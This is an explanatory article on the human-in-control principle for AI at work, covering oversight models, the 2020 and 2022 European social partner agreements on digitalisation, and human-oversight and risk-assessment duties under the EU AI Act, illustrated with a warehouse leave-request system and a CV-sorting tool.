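# The human-in-control principle for AI: law, risk assessment and awareness

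## What it means for people to control an AI system

The human-in-control principle is the rule that people must keep control over AI systems and machines wherever organisations use them. European employers and trade unions included it under that name in a 2020 agreement, and EU law now includes related duties. An AI system here means software that uses data to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, for example about who gets a job interview, a loan or a day off. It is hard to define what counts as control. A manager who clicks "approve" on a list of recommendations is present, and a court may later hold her responsible, but she may have had no way to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

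### One system at three levels

Suppose a warehouse with 300 workers buys software to handle their leave requests. The company that developed the software and put it on the market is the provider, and the warehouse is the deployer because it uses the software in its own work. The software uses the shift rota, a forecast of orders and past leave requests. The warehouse has to decide the software's application level, which covers whether it advises or acts, on which tasks, and for how many people.

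At the lowest level of autonomy, an AI system only advises. When Ana, a forklift driver, asks for the second week of August off, the system recommends that her manager refuse because too few drivers would remain, and nothing happens until the manager decides. At the next level, the system acts unless a person vetoes, so Ana receives the refusal after 24 hours if the manager has not blocked it. At the highest level, the system acts alone. Ana receives the refusal within seconds, and no manager looks at it unless she complains. All three set-ups can run the same code and make the same mistake. If the order forecast is wrong, a manager using the advisory system can notice and approve the leave, whereas the system that acts alone refuses Ana and every other driver who asked for August.

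The advisory system has a human in the loop, meaning that its output takes effect only after a person approves it. The system with the veto has a human on the loop, meaning that it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If Ana's manager is off sick, her request goes unanswered under the advisory system but is refused under the one with the veto.

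Sources use the terms for human control differently. According to a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the EU guidelines reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which is often impossible and not always desirable. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) also lists "human out of the loop", for a system that runs without human input, and "human in command", for people who determine how the system works at a high level.

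Chiodo and colleagues think these labels are too coarse and replace them with a test from the theory of computation. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a program consults as it runs. A consultation counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and stopping the program does not count as a result. If there are no real consultations, the person is only monitoring. If there is exactly one, at the very end, the person completes the machine's work (a many-one reduction). If there is more than one, with no limit fixed beforehand, the person and the machine work the problem out together (a Turing reduction).

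In the warehouse, a manager who can only block the refusal of Ana's request, leaving her with no answer, is monitoring the system. A manager who chooses between "grant", "refuse" and "grant the week after" completes the system's work. In the most involved version, the system would ask the manager questions as it works, such as whether temporary drivers are available or whether a colleague would swap. Chiodo and colleagues see the most potential for safety in this version, because people can catch problems before the final output. However, every added question gives the process more ways to branch, which makes it harder to predict beforehand and to explain afterwards.

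An advisory system can also end up in effect making the decisions, without any change to its settings, if the manager accepts whatever it recommends. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) therefore recommends a presumption of automation, under which the deployer should treat a system as if it operated autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

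### Control before use and control during use

People control an AI system during use when they block a refusal, override a recommendation or switch the software off. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid also describes control before use, when people judge whether a system is safe, lawful and ethical, and whether they understand it well enough to run it. Ana's employer exercises this control by choosing the application level, by limiting the software to requests of three days or less, or by not buying it.

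McDermid argues that control before use can replace control during use, but that this requires better evidence. If people have the time, knowledge and skill to override a system, safety depends partly on them; otherwise it depends entirely on the decision to deploy. What he calls an automated off switch is an intermediate case. In computerised stock markets, for example, such a switch suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The people who rely on it must be confident in advance that it will detect trouble and act fast enough. Systems that cannot simply stop are the hardest to vouch for. A driverless car has to keep driving, perhaps for tens of seconds, until it reaches the side of the road, and a ship may need days to reach port. Engineers call this safe end point a minimum risk state, and they have to show that the system can reach it even while parts of it are failing.

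Even the leave system is hard to suspend without causing problems. The warehouse could have it suspend itself whenever refusals reach twice their usual rate, and send requests to managers instead. But if no manager has drawn up a holiday plan for two years, a shutdown in July would leave the summer's planning to people who have forgotten how to do it. It would also come too late for workers who had already cancelled their August trips.

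The European Data Protection Supervisor regards control during use as the more important kind, since a person can still step in before an output takes effect. It also warns deployers against relying on it, because an organisation that expects its staff to catch errors may test the system too little. When there are too many cases for anyone to look at each one, organisations usually review a sample instead. This is practical, but the review happens after the decisions have taken effect, and it does not directly protect workers whose cases fall outside the sample.

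### What the person needs

For control during use to be real, the person needs information, competence, authority and time.

Some of the information has to come from outside the system. A judge who receives a recommended sentence from a computer can also check it against case law and her own training. McDermid, writing for the University of York, argued that without such independent sources the person may end up "simply clicking 'OK'". Ana's manager needs the reason for the recommendation, but she also needs to see the rota and to know that another driver has offered to swap weeks, which isn't recorded in any database.

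Competence means understanding where the system tends to fail and being able to do the underlying task. The ability to do the task can fade without practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system and may lose the ability to spot a strategic omission, which came from drafting contracts. Checking the system's work requires expertise gained through practice, but the system now does the work that provided that practice. How much this matters depends on the task. A manager can probably relearn how to prepare a rota in a few weeks, but a lawyer can't relearn contract law that quickly.

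People's authority over an AI system depends partly on what the system lets them do and partly on whether anyone would get into trouble if they did it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices like this that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work.

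Time is the easiest condition to check, but perhaps also the one organisations are most likely to neglect, because they often buy such systems for speed. If Ana's manager has four hours for 300 requests, she has an average of 48 seconds for each, including the ones that need a phone call.

In *Human rights in the loop*, published in October 2026, Crick (2026) proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. He argues that unless an arrangement passes all three, a human in the loop can hide the fact that the organisation has handed the decision over. Crick, a scientific adviser in the British government who was writing in a personal capacity, treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and machinery. It depends on what information reaches the responsible person, whether she understands how the system fails, and whether she has time to act. Authority,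 in his view, requires both genuine permission and the practical power to act on one's own judgement.

Contestability adds a check that Ana herself can use. To do so, she has to know that software played a part in the refusal, get reasons that bear on her own case, and have somewhere to take a challenge that can lead to a remedy. Even a well-informed manager with plenty of time can treat her unfairly, and she may be the first to notice.

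The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta starts from the question of who should be liable when an AI-assisted decision causes harm. Her abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), names four material conditions of control. The person must have access to the relevant information, understand how the system works, have a real chance to contradict it, and have enough power to intervene and change the outcome. The first two closely match information and understanding in the list above. She splits authority into the ability to disagree and the ability to change the outcome. She does not list time separately, though it is hard to see how a person could have a real chance to contradict the system in 48 seconds. She deliberately omits traceability because a record of who did what is evidence about control but does not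 create it.

Under her approach, if Ana's manager signed the refusal but lacked control over the decision, liability does not pass automatically to the warehouse or the software provider. A court would have to find out who controlled the relevant technical and organisational conditions, and whether the poor oversight caused the harm.

Unlike either list, Sterz and colleagues treat wanting to do the job well as a separate condition. Their conditions are causal power, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep one's attention on a dull task) and "fitting intentions", which in practice means wanting to reduce the risk. The Australian debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt shows why intentions matter. Between 2016 and 2019 it matched welfare claimants' reported income against tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally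 responsible for reviewing the notices. In the European Data Protection Supervisor's reading, they had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Ana's manager could likewise meet the other three conditions but lack fitting intentions because her bonus depends on a fully staffed August.

### Meaningful human control

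The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and within a year it was a central theme of United Nations talks. States liked the phrase without agreeing on what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical basis with two necessary conditions. The first, "tracking", requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and to change when they change. They cite an image classifier that gave good answers but told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A leave system that refuses late requests because managers used to refuse them has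 the same defect if the managers were actually concerned about staff cover. The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately hold that person to account for them.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, stresses that control is exerted not only by the operator but also, at a distance, by designers, regulators and society at large. So even a leave system that acts alone could meet the tracing condition, if the personnel director who set its rules understands them and answers for the results. Putting a junior reviewer at the end of the process to take the blame would not meet the condition. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this arrangement,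 in which the reviewer absorbs the accountability and a faulty system stays in service. Meaningful human control is still only a minimum requirement, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet it while pursuing bad goals. Calvert also finds that the concept does not yet give engineers explicit enough guidance.

### What law, risk assessment and awareness each do

Law creates duties and rights. For example, it can require the warehouse to give Ana's manager the power to override the software, entitle Ana to reasons, and let a court enforce both. But a general rule cannot establish whether this particular software is safe enough for this task. That requires a risk assessment, in which assessors identify what could go wrong, estimate how badly and how often, and decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures, is acceptable at the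 proposed application level.

Liu and Xu suggest a rough scale for how much an AI system should be allowed to decide. It would have full decision power in low-risk routine work such as data entry, make proposals under human supervision in moderate-risk work such as content moderation, and only provide support in high-risk uses such as surgical robots. Leave requests fit this scale badly because most are routine, but refusing someone leave to attend a parent's funeral is not. A careful assessment might allow the system to grant leave by itself but never to refuse it.

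Awareness allows people to use the control they have. Ana cannot challenge a decision if she does not know software had a part in it, and her manager will not override a forecast if nobody has shown her its weaknesses. The European Data Protection Supervisor wants training to cover the system's limits, the steps for rejecting an output, and a sample of real failures, since seeing failures in training can reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The effect of training fades, though, particularly when errors are rare. In X-ray screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows operators whether they caught them. The warehouse could do much the same with an invented leave request and a plainly wrong recommendation.

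## The 2020 European agreement that named the principle

European employers and trade unions gave the human-in-control principle its name in the *Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*, which they signed on 22 June 2020. The signatories, who call themselves the European Social Partners (2020), represent the whole economy rather than a single industry. BusinessEurope signed for private employers, SMEunited for small and medium-sized firms, and CEEP (now SGI Europe) for employers in public services. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed for workers, together with a committee representing professional and managerial staff.

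The talks ran from June 2019 to March 2020, according to ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022), a clause-by-clause commentary edited by the union side's negotiators. The signatories noted that most European enterprises were still in the early stages of using AI at the time. The agreement covers employers and workers throughout the EU and the European Economic Area, in the private and public sectors, including platform workers who count as employees under national law. It addresses four subjects: digital skills and job security, the boundary between working time and free time, AI and human control, and dignity and surveillance. The third chapter, on AI, is only about a page long.

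### The chapter on AI, clause by clause

In the chapter's key sentence, the signatories agreed that people's control over machines and AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace" and should be the basis for using robots and AI there, "whilst respecting and complying with safety and security controls". They did not explain that last condition, but it presumably stops anyone from citing human control as a reason to disable a safety device, such as an automatic brake on a forklift.

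The chapter does not define control or specify who must have it, over which decisions, or at what point. In the warehouse example, an employer whose managers approve every refusal of leave could claim to follow the principle. So could an employer whose managers have 24 hours to veto a refusal, and perhaps even one whose personnel director wrote the rules for a system that then acts alone. ETUC's guide does not clarify this, since its comment on the sentence repeats it almost word for word.

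The agreement then lists three components of "trustworthy AI". A system should be lawful, fair, transparent, safe and secure. It should follow "agreed ethical standards". And it should be technically and socially robust and sustainable, because even well-meant systems can cause harm. The signatories took these components from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which say AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They added the word "agreed" to the ethical standards but did not specify who has to agree to them. The components apply throughout a system's life, so a check at the time of purchase is not enough. Employers "must" respect them when they deploy a system, which is the only use of "must" in a chapter that usually uses "should".

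The signatories also wanted employers and unions to address possible tensions between human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (people's ability to get an explanation of a decision). For example, a manager who can override the leave software whenever she likes has more control, but she can also favour her friends. The chapter offers no method for resolving these conflicts.

It then lists four measures for the deployment of AI systems, under the heading "Measures to be considered include":

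- Deployment should follow the human-in-control principle.
- It should be safe, meaning that it should prevent harm, and there should be a risk assessment.
- It should be fair, so that workers and groups are free from unfair bias and discrimination.
- It needs to be transparent and explicable, with effective oversight and checks to prevent erroneous output.

The first measure is circular because it refers to a principle the chapter has not defined. Only the fourth has a sliding scale. How much explanation a system needs depends on the context, the severity and the consequences, so refusing leave for a parent's funeral would require more explanation than refusing a shift swap.

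Another provision covers AI in personnel decisions such as recruitment, evaluation, promotion and dismissal. Employers should tell workers about their use of AI, and an affected worker can ask for human intervention, contest the decision, or both, "along with testing of the AI outcomes". The provision appears in the fourth chapter of the published layout, on dignity and surveillance, but ETUC treats it as part of the third. It is probably the most useful part of the agreement for Ana, the forklift driver whose August leave the software refused, because it gives her something specific to ask for.

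### What the risk assessment covers

The signatories gave four examples of what the risk assessment should cover: physical integrity, psychological safety, confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) and cognitive fatigue (mental tiredness after long concentration). The assessment should also include opportunities to improve safety, so it can count in a system's favour. A scheduling system that keeps tired drivers off night shifts, for instance, would get credit for preventing accidents.

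Physical integrity and psychological safety concern harm to people. Confirmation bias and cognitive fatigue can also be harmful in themselves, but they weaken the control people are supposed to have as well. A manager who already thinks Ana takes too much time off will readily accept a recommendation to refuse her request, and a manager reviewing the 250th request of the day may accept any recommendation. An assessor could use these two items to test whether the human control in a deployment is real. The signatories did not make this connection, and they left out automation bias.

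The chapter also sets no threshold for "safe". If it means that a system prevents all harm, no system qualifies, since even a good leave system will sometimes refuse someone wrongly. If it means that the remaining risk is acceptable, someone has to decide how much risk that is. It is also unclear whether a lost holiday counts as harm. The chapter does not specify who carries out the assessment or what follows from a bad result, and it does not require the assessment to be finished before the system goes live. An employer could document serious risks and deploy the system anyway without contradicting the text.

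In *The European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*, Senatori (2020) relates the assessment to the risk-based approach that the European Commission was developing at the same time. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission proposed always treating AI as high-risk when it is used in recruitment or in situations affecting workers' rights. Under the Commission's approach, a higher risk justifies stricter rules, but the agreement doesn't state any consequence for the level of risk.

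### The five-stage process

The agreement is more detailed about how employers and workers should reach decisions together. ETUC's guide records that this process was the employers' main priority, while the unions cared more about the issues it would cover. The final text combines the two. The process has five stages, which would look something like this in the warehouse:

1. **Joint exploration.** Management and workers' representatives raise awareness of the technology and build enough trust to discuss it openly. They might begin with a demonstration of the leave software.
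2. **Joint mapping.** They list the benefits, the risks and possible measures. Drivers may get faster answers but lose the chance to explain their family circumstances.
3. **Overview and strategy.** They agree on goals, such as answering requests within a day without refusing more of them.
4. **Measures.** They settle priorities, timing, roles and resources, and can run a pilot, for example by letting the software only advise managers in one department for three months.
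5. **Monitoring and evaluation.** They assess the results together and decide whether to go round again.

Awareness-raising is the first of the agreement's stated aims. It is also part of the first stage, and in the fifth the parties ask whether they need more of it. The signatories meant a shared understanding, among employers, workers and their representatives, of the opportunities and challenges of digital technology. To override a particular system, Ana's manager would need more specific knowledge of how it fails. ETUC calls awareness-raising "just a first step" and wants concrete measures to follow at every level.

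Senatori considers the process the agreement's most promising feature. Research on organisations has shown that workers normally get involved only once a technology is in place, after management has made the important decisions about its design and adoption. The agreement would involve their representatives at every stage, and it entitles them to the facilities and information they need to take part. Repeated review also suits AI systems that learn from new data, because a system that was acceptable at one review may behave differently by the next. Senatori sees this as a step forward but does not take its effectiveness for granted.

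One reason for doubt is that the process has no rule for resolving disagreements. Suppose the workers' representatives want the leave software only to advise, but management wants it to act alone. The agreement requires respect for workers' interests, but also for "employers' prerogatives in terms of work organisation". Management can go ahead with its plan unless national law or a collective agreement provides otherwise.

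### Legal force

Article 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives social partners two ways to put such an agreement into effect. Their member organisations can carry it out through their own national procedures, such as collective bargaining. Or, for matters within the EU's powers over social policy, the signatories can jointly ask the Commission to propose a decision that would make the agreement binding EU law. The Council, where national governments are represented, then decides whether to adopt it.

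The signatories chose to implement the 2020 agreement through national procedures. It commits their members "to promote and to implement tools and measures, where necessary", at national, sectoral or company level. ETUC reads this as binding on every member organisation, with a deadline of 22 June 2023. The members had to report on their progress, and the signatories planned yearly summaries followed by a full report in the fourth year. The agreement sets no penalties, but if a country's organisations had still done nothing after four years, the European signatories would work with them to find a way forward.

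The agreement therefore gives Ana no right that she could enforce in court. If her employer installs the leave software without a risk assessment, she needs a national law or collective agreement that makes the assessment compulsory. Employers and governments can't use the agreement to reduce workers' existing protection, but it adds no protection by itself.

Senatori finds the contents disappointing for the same reason. The measures are optional and illustrative, with no order of priority, but he thinks rules on technology at work should address the risk that power shifts from workers to employers. He also criticises the provision on personnel decisions. Workers may contest a decision, but the signatories took no clear position on whether they can have it reversed when the AI was wrong. Senatori contrasts this with the stronger position of a committee of the European Parliament, which wanted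 employers to tell workers how to request a human review to get an automated decision reversed.

Mangan (2021), in *Agreement to Discuss*, is even more sceptical. He welcomes that AI is one of the four subjects, and credits the signatories with bringing workers' representatives into the early discussions about digitalisation. But he finds it unclear what those discussions are supposed to achieve, and the signatories did not even define digitalisation. He sees a risk that the agreement will be cited often but lead to little action. He also warns that transparency can be an illusion, since an explanation of an AI decision helps only workers who know enough about the technology to understand it.

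Mangan contrasts the agreement with the European social partners' 2002 agreement on telework, which defined telework, made it voluntary, and included rules such as equal workloads for teleworkers and comparable staff on the premises. Unions and employers in the member states could build on that text directly, and according to Senatori, Italy did little more than translate it. A short, definite text is easier to apply than an open one, but digitalisation is a much wider subject than telework, and Senatori accepts that a single set of solutions would not have suited every company size, sector and job.

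Senatori also points to a way of giving the process more legal weight. EU directives already oblige many employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation. A warehouse with 300 workers is large enough to fall under these rules, and handing leave decisions to software might well count as such a change. Its workers could then rely on the directives to obtain a consultation and use the agreement's five stages to plan it. Senatori thinks this continuing involvement suits digitalisation better than collective bargaining alone, because representatives can influence decisions as management makes them, whereas a bargained rule is fixed beforehand. However, the employer only has to consult, so the workers have no veto.

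### The 2022 agreement for central government

In October 2022, the joint delegation of central government trade unions (TUNED) and the public employers' representative (EUPAE) went further in their *European framework agreement of European social dialogue committee for central government administrations*. It sets out "common minimum requirements" and provides for individual and collective rights, whereas the 2020 agreement offers measures to consider.

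It also ties risk assessment more closely to the decision to use a system. Before an administration introduces or deepens digitalisation, it must consider its workers' health and safety on the basis of risk assessments. Deepening includes changes to a system already in use, so the duty also applies when the application level, in the terms used here, rises. For example, if a ministry bought software to advise its managers on leave and later let it refuse requests by itself, the ministry would need to consider the risks again.

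The ministry has to take health and safety into account, but it still does not have to drop a system that the assessment finds dangerous. Employers organise the assessments in close consultation with trade unions to protect physical, mental and cognitive health. The assessments "may, as a minimum, include" a list of risk factors, so even the minimum is optional. The list covers staffing levels, workload, changes in work organisation and job content, discrimination, side effects of connected tools, and working at night, alone or at home. It also covers access to public services and their quality, so the assessment can extend to the people who use a service as well as those who provide it. As in 2020, there is no threshold for acceptable risk.

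The 2022 text is much more specific about control. Its "human-in-command" approach requires decision making to remain transparent, explainable, comprehensible and reversible. Senatori had found reversibility missing from the 2020 agreement. The administration must have access to the algorithms' source code, and it should invest in its own IT expertise so that it keeps full control over how it uses AI. Workers' representatives are to be closely involved before an AI system is introduced or its use is deepened. The administration must also remain free to reject a particular type of AI altogether, which protects people's control over AI before it is used.

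CESI, a confederation of independent trade unions, belongs to the TUNED delegation. When the parties signed, CESI's *EU social dialogue* called the agreement "a direct source of rights" for workers in central government. This was premature, because the agreement's final article gives member states two years to adopt the necessary laws, starting only when the Council adopts a decision, which the Commission would first have to propose.

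The same two parties had earlier agreed on rules for informing and consulting central government staff and asked for a Council decision to make them binding. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission refused on 5 March 2018, and the European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU) went to court, losing in 2019 and again on appeal in 2021. The General Court held that the Commission may decide for itself whether to propose making such an agreement binding, as CESI's *EU Court of Justice rules against equal information and consultation rights* explains. Mangan thinks this dispute, along with the Commission's refusal to propose an agreement for hairdressers, helps explain why the 2020 signatories wrote about process and avoided firm rules.

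The parties sent the 2022 agreement to the Commission for a legal assessment. The Brussels Times' *A digital leap for central government workers* reported that they were still waiting for a decision more than a year later. EPSU reported that Nicolas Schmit, then the commissioner for jobs and social rights, met the parties on 19 February and reassured them that their agreement was in friends' hands. It is unclear whether the Commission ever reached a final decision. Until the Council acts, the 2022 agreement's stricter wording on AI has no more legal force for an individual civil servant than the 2020 agreement has for Ana.

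### What happened in seven countries

The deadline for carrying out the 2020 agreement passed in June 2023. The *Final Comparative Report* of TransFormWork 2, an EU-funded project, came out in 2026 and gives an impression of how far the principle had spread by the end of 2025. The Confederation of Independent Trade Unions in Bulgaria coordinated the project, with partners from unions, employers' organisations and a university. The project covered Bulgaria, Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Poland and Romania.

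The partners first reviewed each country's laws, policies and collective agreements. They then sent separate questionnaires to managers and trade union representatives in education, financial services, health, industrial production and news media, although each country team could choose four of the five sectors. The table shows their findings on the principle alongside TransFormWork 2's figures for the share of enterprises that use AI in each country.

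| Country | Enterprises using AI | Human-in-control principle |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 21.6% | Known and partially applied |
| Ireland | 20.0% | Known and partially applied |
| Italy | 16.4% | Known and partially applied |
| Cyprus | 9.3% | Known but rarely applied |
| Poland | 8.4% | Known but rarely applied |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% | Largely unknown |
| Romania | 5.2% | Largely unknown |

The principle is best known in countries where the most enterprises use AI. This makes it hard to attribute differences in awareness to the agreement, since people may start asking about human control once AI reaches their workplace. Collective bargaining practices probably matter too. Italy has sectoral and company agreements that explicitly cover AI, while Bulgaria and Romania have almost none.

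TransFormWork 2 describes consulting workers or their representatives before introducing AI systems as "the exception rather than the rule" in all seven countries, especially in small and medium-sized private firms and in subsidiaries of multinationals. If that is right, most employers skip the opening stages of the 2020 process, which are the ones Senatori valued most.

The evidence is thin, however, and the project team does not consider its findings representative of the sectors it covered. The team describes the research as qualitative, with detailed answers in some places and few in others. In Bulgaria, 29 managers and 54 union representatives answered the questionnaires across all five sectors, and 27 of those representatives worked in education. Five managers and five union representatives came from the financial sector.

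Some details also fit poorly with the country ratings. Respondents in Bulgarian education reported that schools generally inform and consult staff before adopting AI. In Romania, where the principle is supposedly largely unknown, some media respondents had workplace rules on it. Bulgaria amended its Labour Code in 2024, after negotiations between its national social partners, to require human oversight of automated systems that affect workers' rights. So a country can legally require human oversight even if few people at work have heard of the principle behind it. The ratings are best read as informed impressions from people who work in this field.

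Some Bulgarian respondents had clear ideas about what the principle should mean. The Independent Teachers' Union wants to prohibit AI from making final decisions on dismissal, demotion or the award of contracts. It also wants risk assessments for discrimination and bias, a right to challenge algorithmic decisions, and less administrative work for teachers if AI adds to their load. Employers in industrial production proposed mandatory labels on decisions made by AI. These proposals are easier to check than a general guarantee of control because they concern specific practices, such as letting software make the final decision to dismiss a teacher.

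The project partners recommend both raising awareness and creating new duties. They want every national union and employers' organisation to adopt, by the end of 2027, a charter calling for employees to be involved before any significant introduction of AI that affects their work. By 2030, sectoral and company agreements in high-risk areas should contain clauses on AI, including requirements for a prior joint impact assessment and human oversight, and rights to an explanation and to contest decisions. At European level, the partners want a new agreement or a directive on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers. Before a company deploys any system that is high-risk under the EU AI Act or affects working conditions, management and workers' representatives should jointly assess its impact.

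The partners also recommend that companies "guarantee the Human-in-Control principle in practice". They mean mainly that everyone who uses AI for hiring, task allocation, evaluation or dismissal should know how the system works, including its risks, biases and possible errors. People should also be able to ask for further justification of a decision or to appeal. This would give Ana's manager much of the information and some of the competence she needs, but it would not give her more than 48 seconds per request or protect her from a director who dislikes overrides.

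## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, turns parts of the human-in-control principle into legal duties. Unlike the 2020 agreement, it specifies who must do what and backs most of these duties with fines. But most of the duties cover only "high-risk" AI systems, and after an amendment in July 2026 they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

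High-risk systems are either safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or AI intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and policing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives refusing a leave request as an example of a decision on the terms of employment. The software that refused Ana's August leave would therefore fall under Annex III, but software that only set her lunch break within an assigned shift would not.

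A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring a manager's approval. In the Commission's reading, software still makes the decision if the manager who formally takes it relies significantly on the software's output.

### What the provider must build

Article 14, *Human Oversight*, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Software that refuses employees' leave requests by itself therefore needs stronger measures than software that only advises on them.

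The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

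For Ana's manager, this could mean a warning that the order forecast is unreliable in August, a screen showing the reasons for each recommendation, a button for granting leave even when the system recommends refusing it, and a switch that sends all requests back to managers. The second item on Article 14's list is weaker than it looks because it requires only awareness of automation bias, and a manager can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.

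The Act's most specific rule on human oversight covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a concert venue could legally use cameras to match visitors to a list of banned people, two employees would each have to check a match before anyone turned the visitor away. The rule doesn't cover a gate that compares a worker's face with the photo on her own staff card, because the gate only verifies that she is who she claims to be. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate.

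Article 9 makes the provider responsible for risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also take account of what it learns once the system is on the market. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, a provider that knows its order forecast fails every August should fix the forecast before asking managers to watch for bad refusals.

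The residual risk must then be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. A provider that finds it unacceptable may not put the system on the market. This is stricter than the 2020 agreement, under which a risk assessment had no stated consequence. However, the provider makes this judgement itself, usually without an outside check, and the Act sets no level of acceptable risk.

Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If Ana's manager accepts every refusal in order to protect her bonus, no software update will solve the problem, so the risk falls outside the provider's assessment.

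### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the warehouse must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts using a high-risk system, though this article does not oblige it to consult them.

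A person needs information, competence, authority and time for control to be real. Articles 14 and 26 together cover the first three. A deployer that discouraged overrides, as some managers in Poland's employment services did, would struggle to show that its overseers had authority. The Act does not mention time, but it might count as part of the "support" that Article 26 requires. If so, giving Ana's manager 48 seconds per request could be unlawful. Courts cannot test this reading until the duty applies.

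Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They are mainly public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The deployer has to describe:

- how, how long and how often it will use the system
- who is likely to be affected, and which specific harms they face
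- how it will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the supervisory authority of the results. If any of the points in the assessment changes, the deployer has to update it. For example, if a ministry's software went from advising on leave requests to refusing them, the ministry would have to revise its description of human oversight. Article 27 does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so the ministry could record a serious risk and continue using the software.

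The private warehouse has no such duty, even if it uses the same software as the ministry. The provider's assessment does not cover the effect of the manager's bonus, so nobody has to assess that effect under the AI Act.

### A CV-sorting tool that gets more to do

Three separate rules in the Act can apply when the application level rises: an exemption for minor tasks, a rule on who becomes the provider, and a requirement to reassess a system after a substantial modification. The Act has no general rule for such a rise. For example, the warehouse might receive 2,000 applications for 40 jobs and buy a tool to deal with them.

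At first, the tool only formats the applications. It copies qualifications and past jobs from each CV into a database that recruiters can search. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but Article 6(3) exempts a system if it meets any of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, and does not replace or influence these without proper human review.
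- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Commission gives an almost identical tool as an example of an exempt system. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, documents its reasoning and registers the tool in an EU database. Neither the provider nor the warehouse then has any of the high-risk duties. The July 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the entry, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a doubtful exemption.

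The exemption covers very little beyond formatting. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool does not qualify if it labels material "useful" or "less useful", or if it makes a specific recommendation on a case. A provider cannot avoid this by splitting the tool into a formatting module and a scoring module, because the two count as one system if together they influence a decision. A tool is never exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

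In the second version, the tool scores each CV against the job description, ranks the applicants and lists the 200 highest-scoring. The recruiters can still read all 2,000 applications and ignore the ranking. The Commission nevertheless considers such tools high-risk, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision and could, for example, push women or people with disabilities down the list. Scoring people's suitability will usually also count as profiling.

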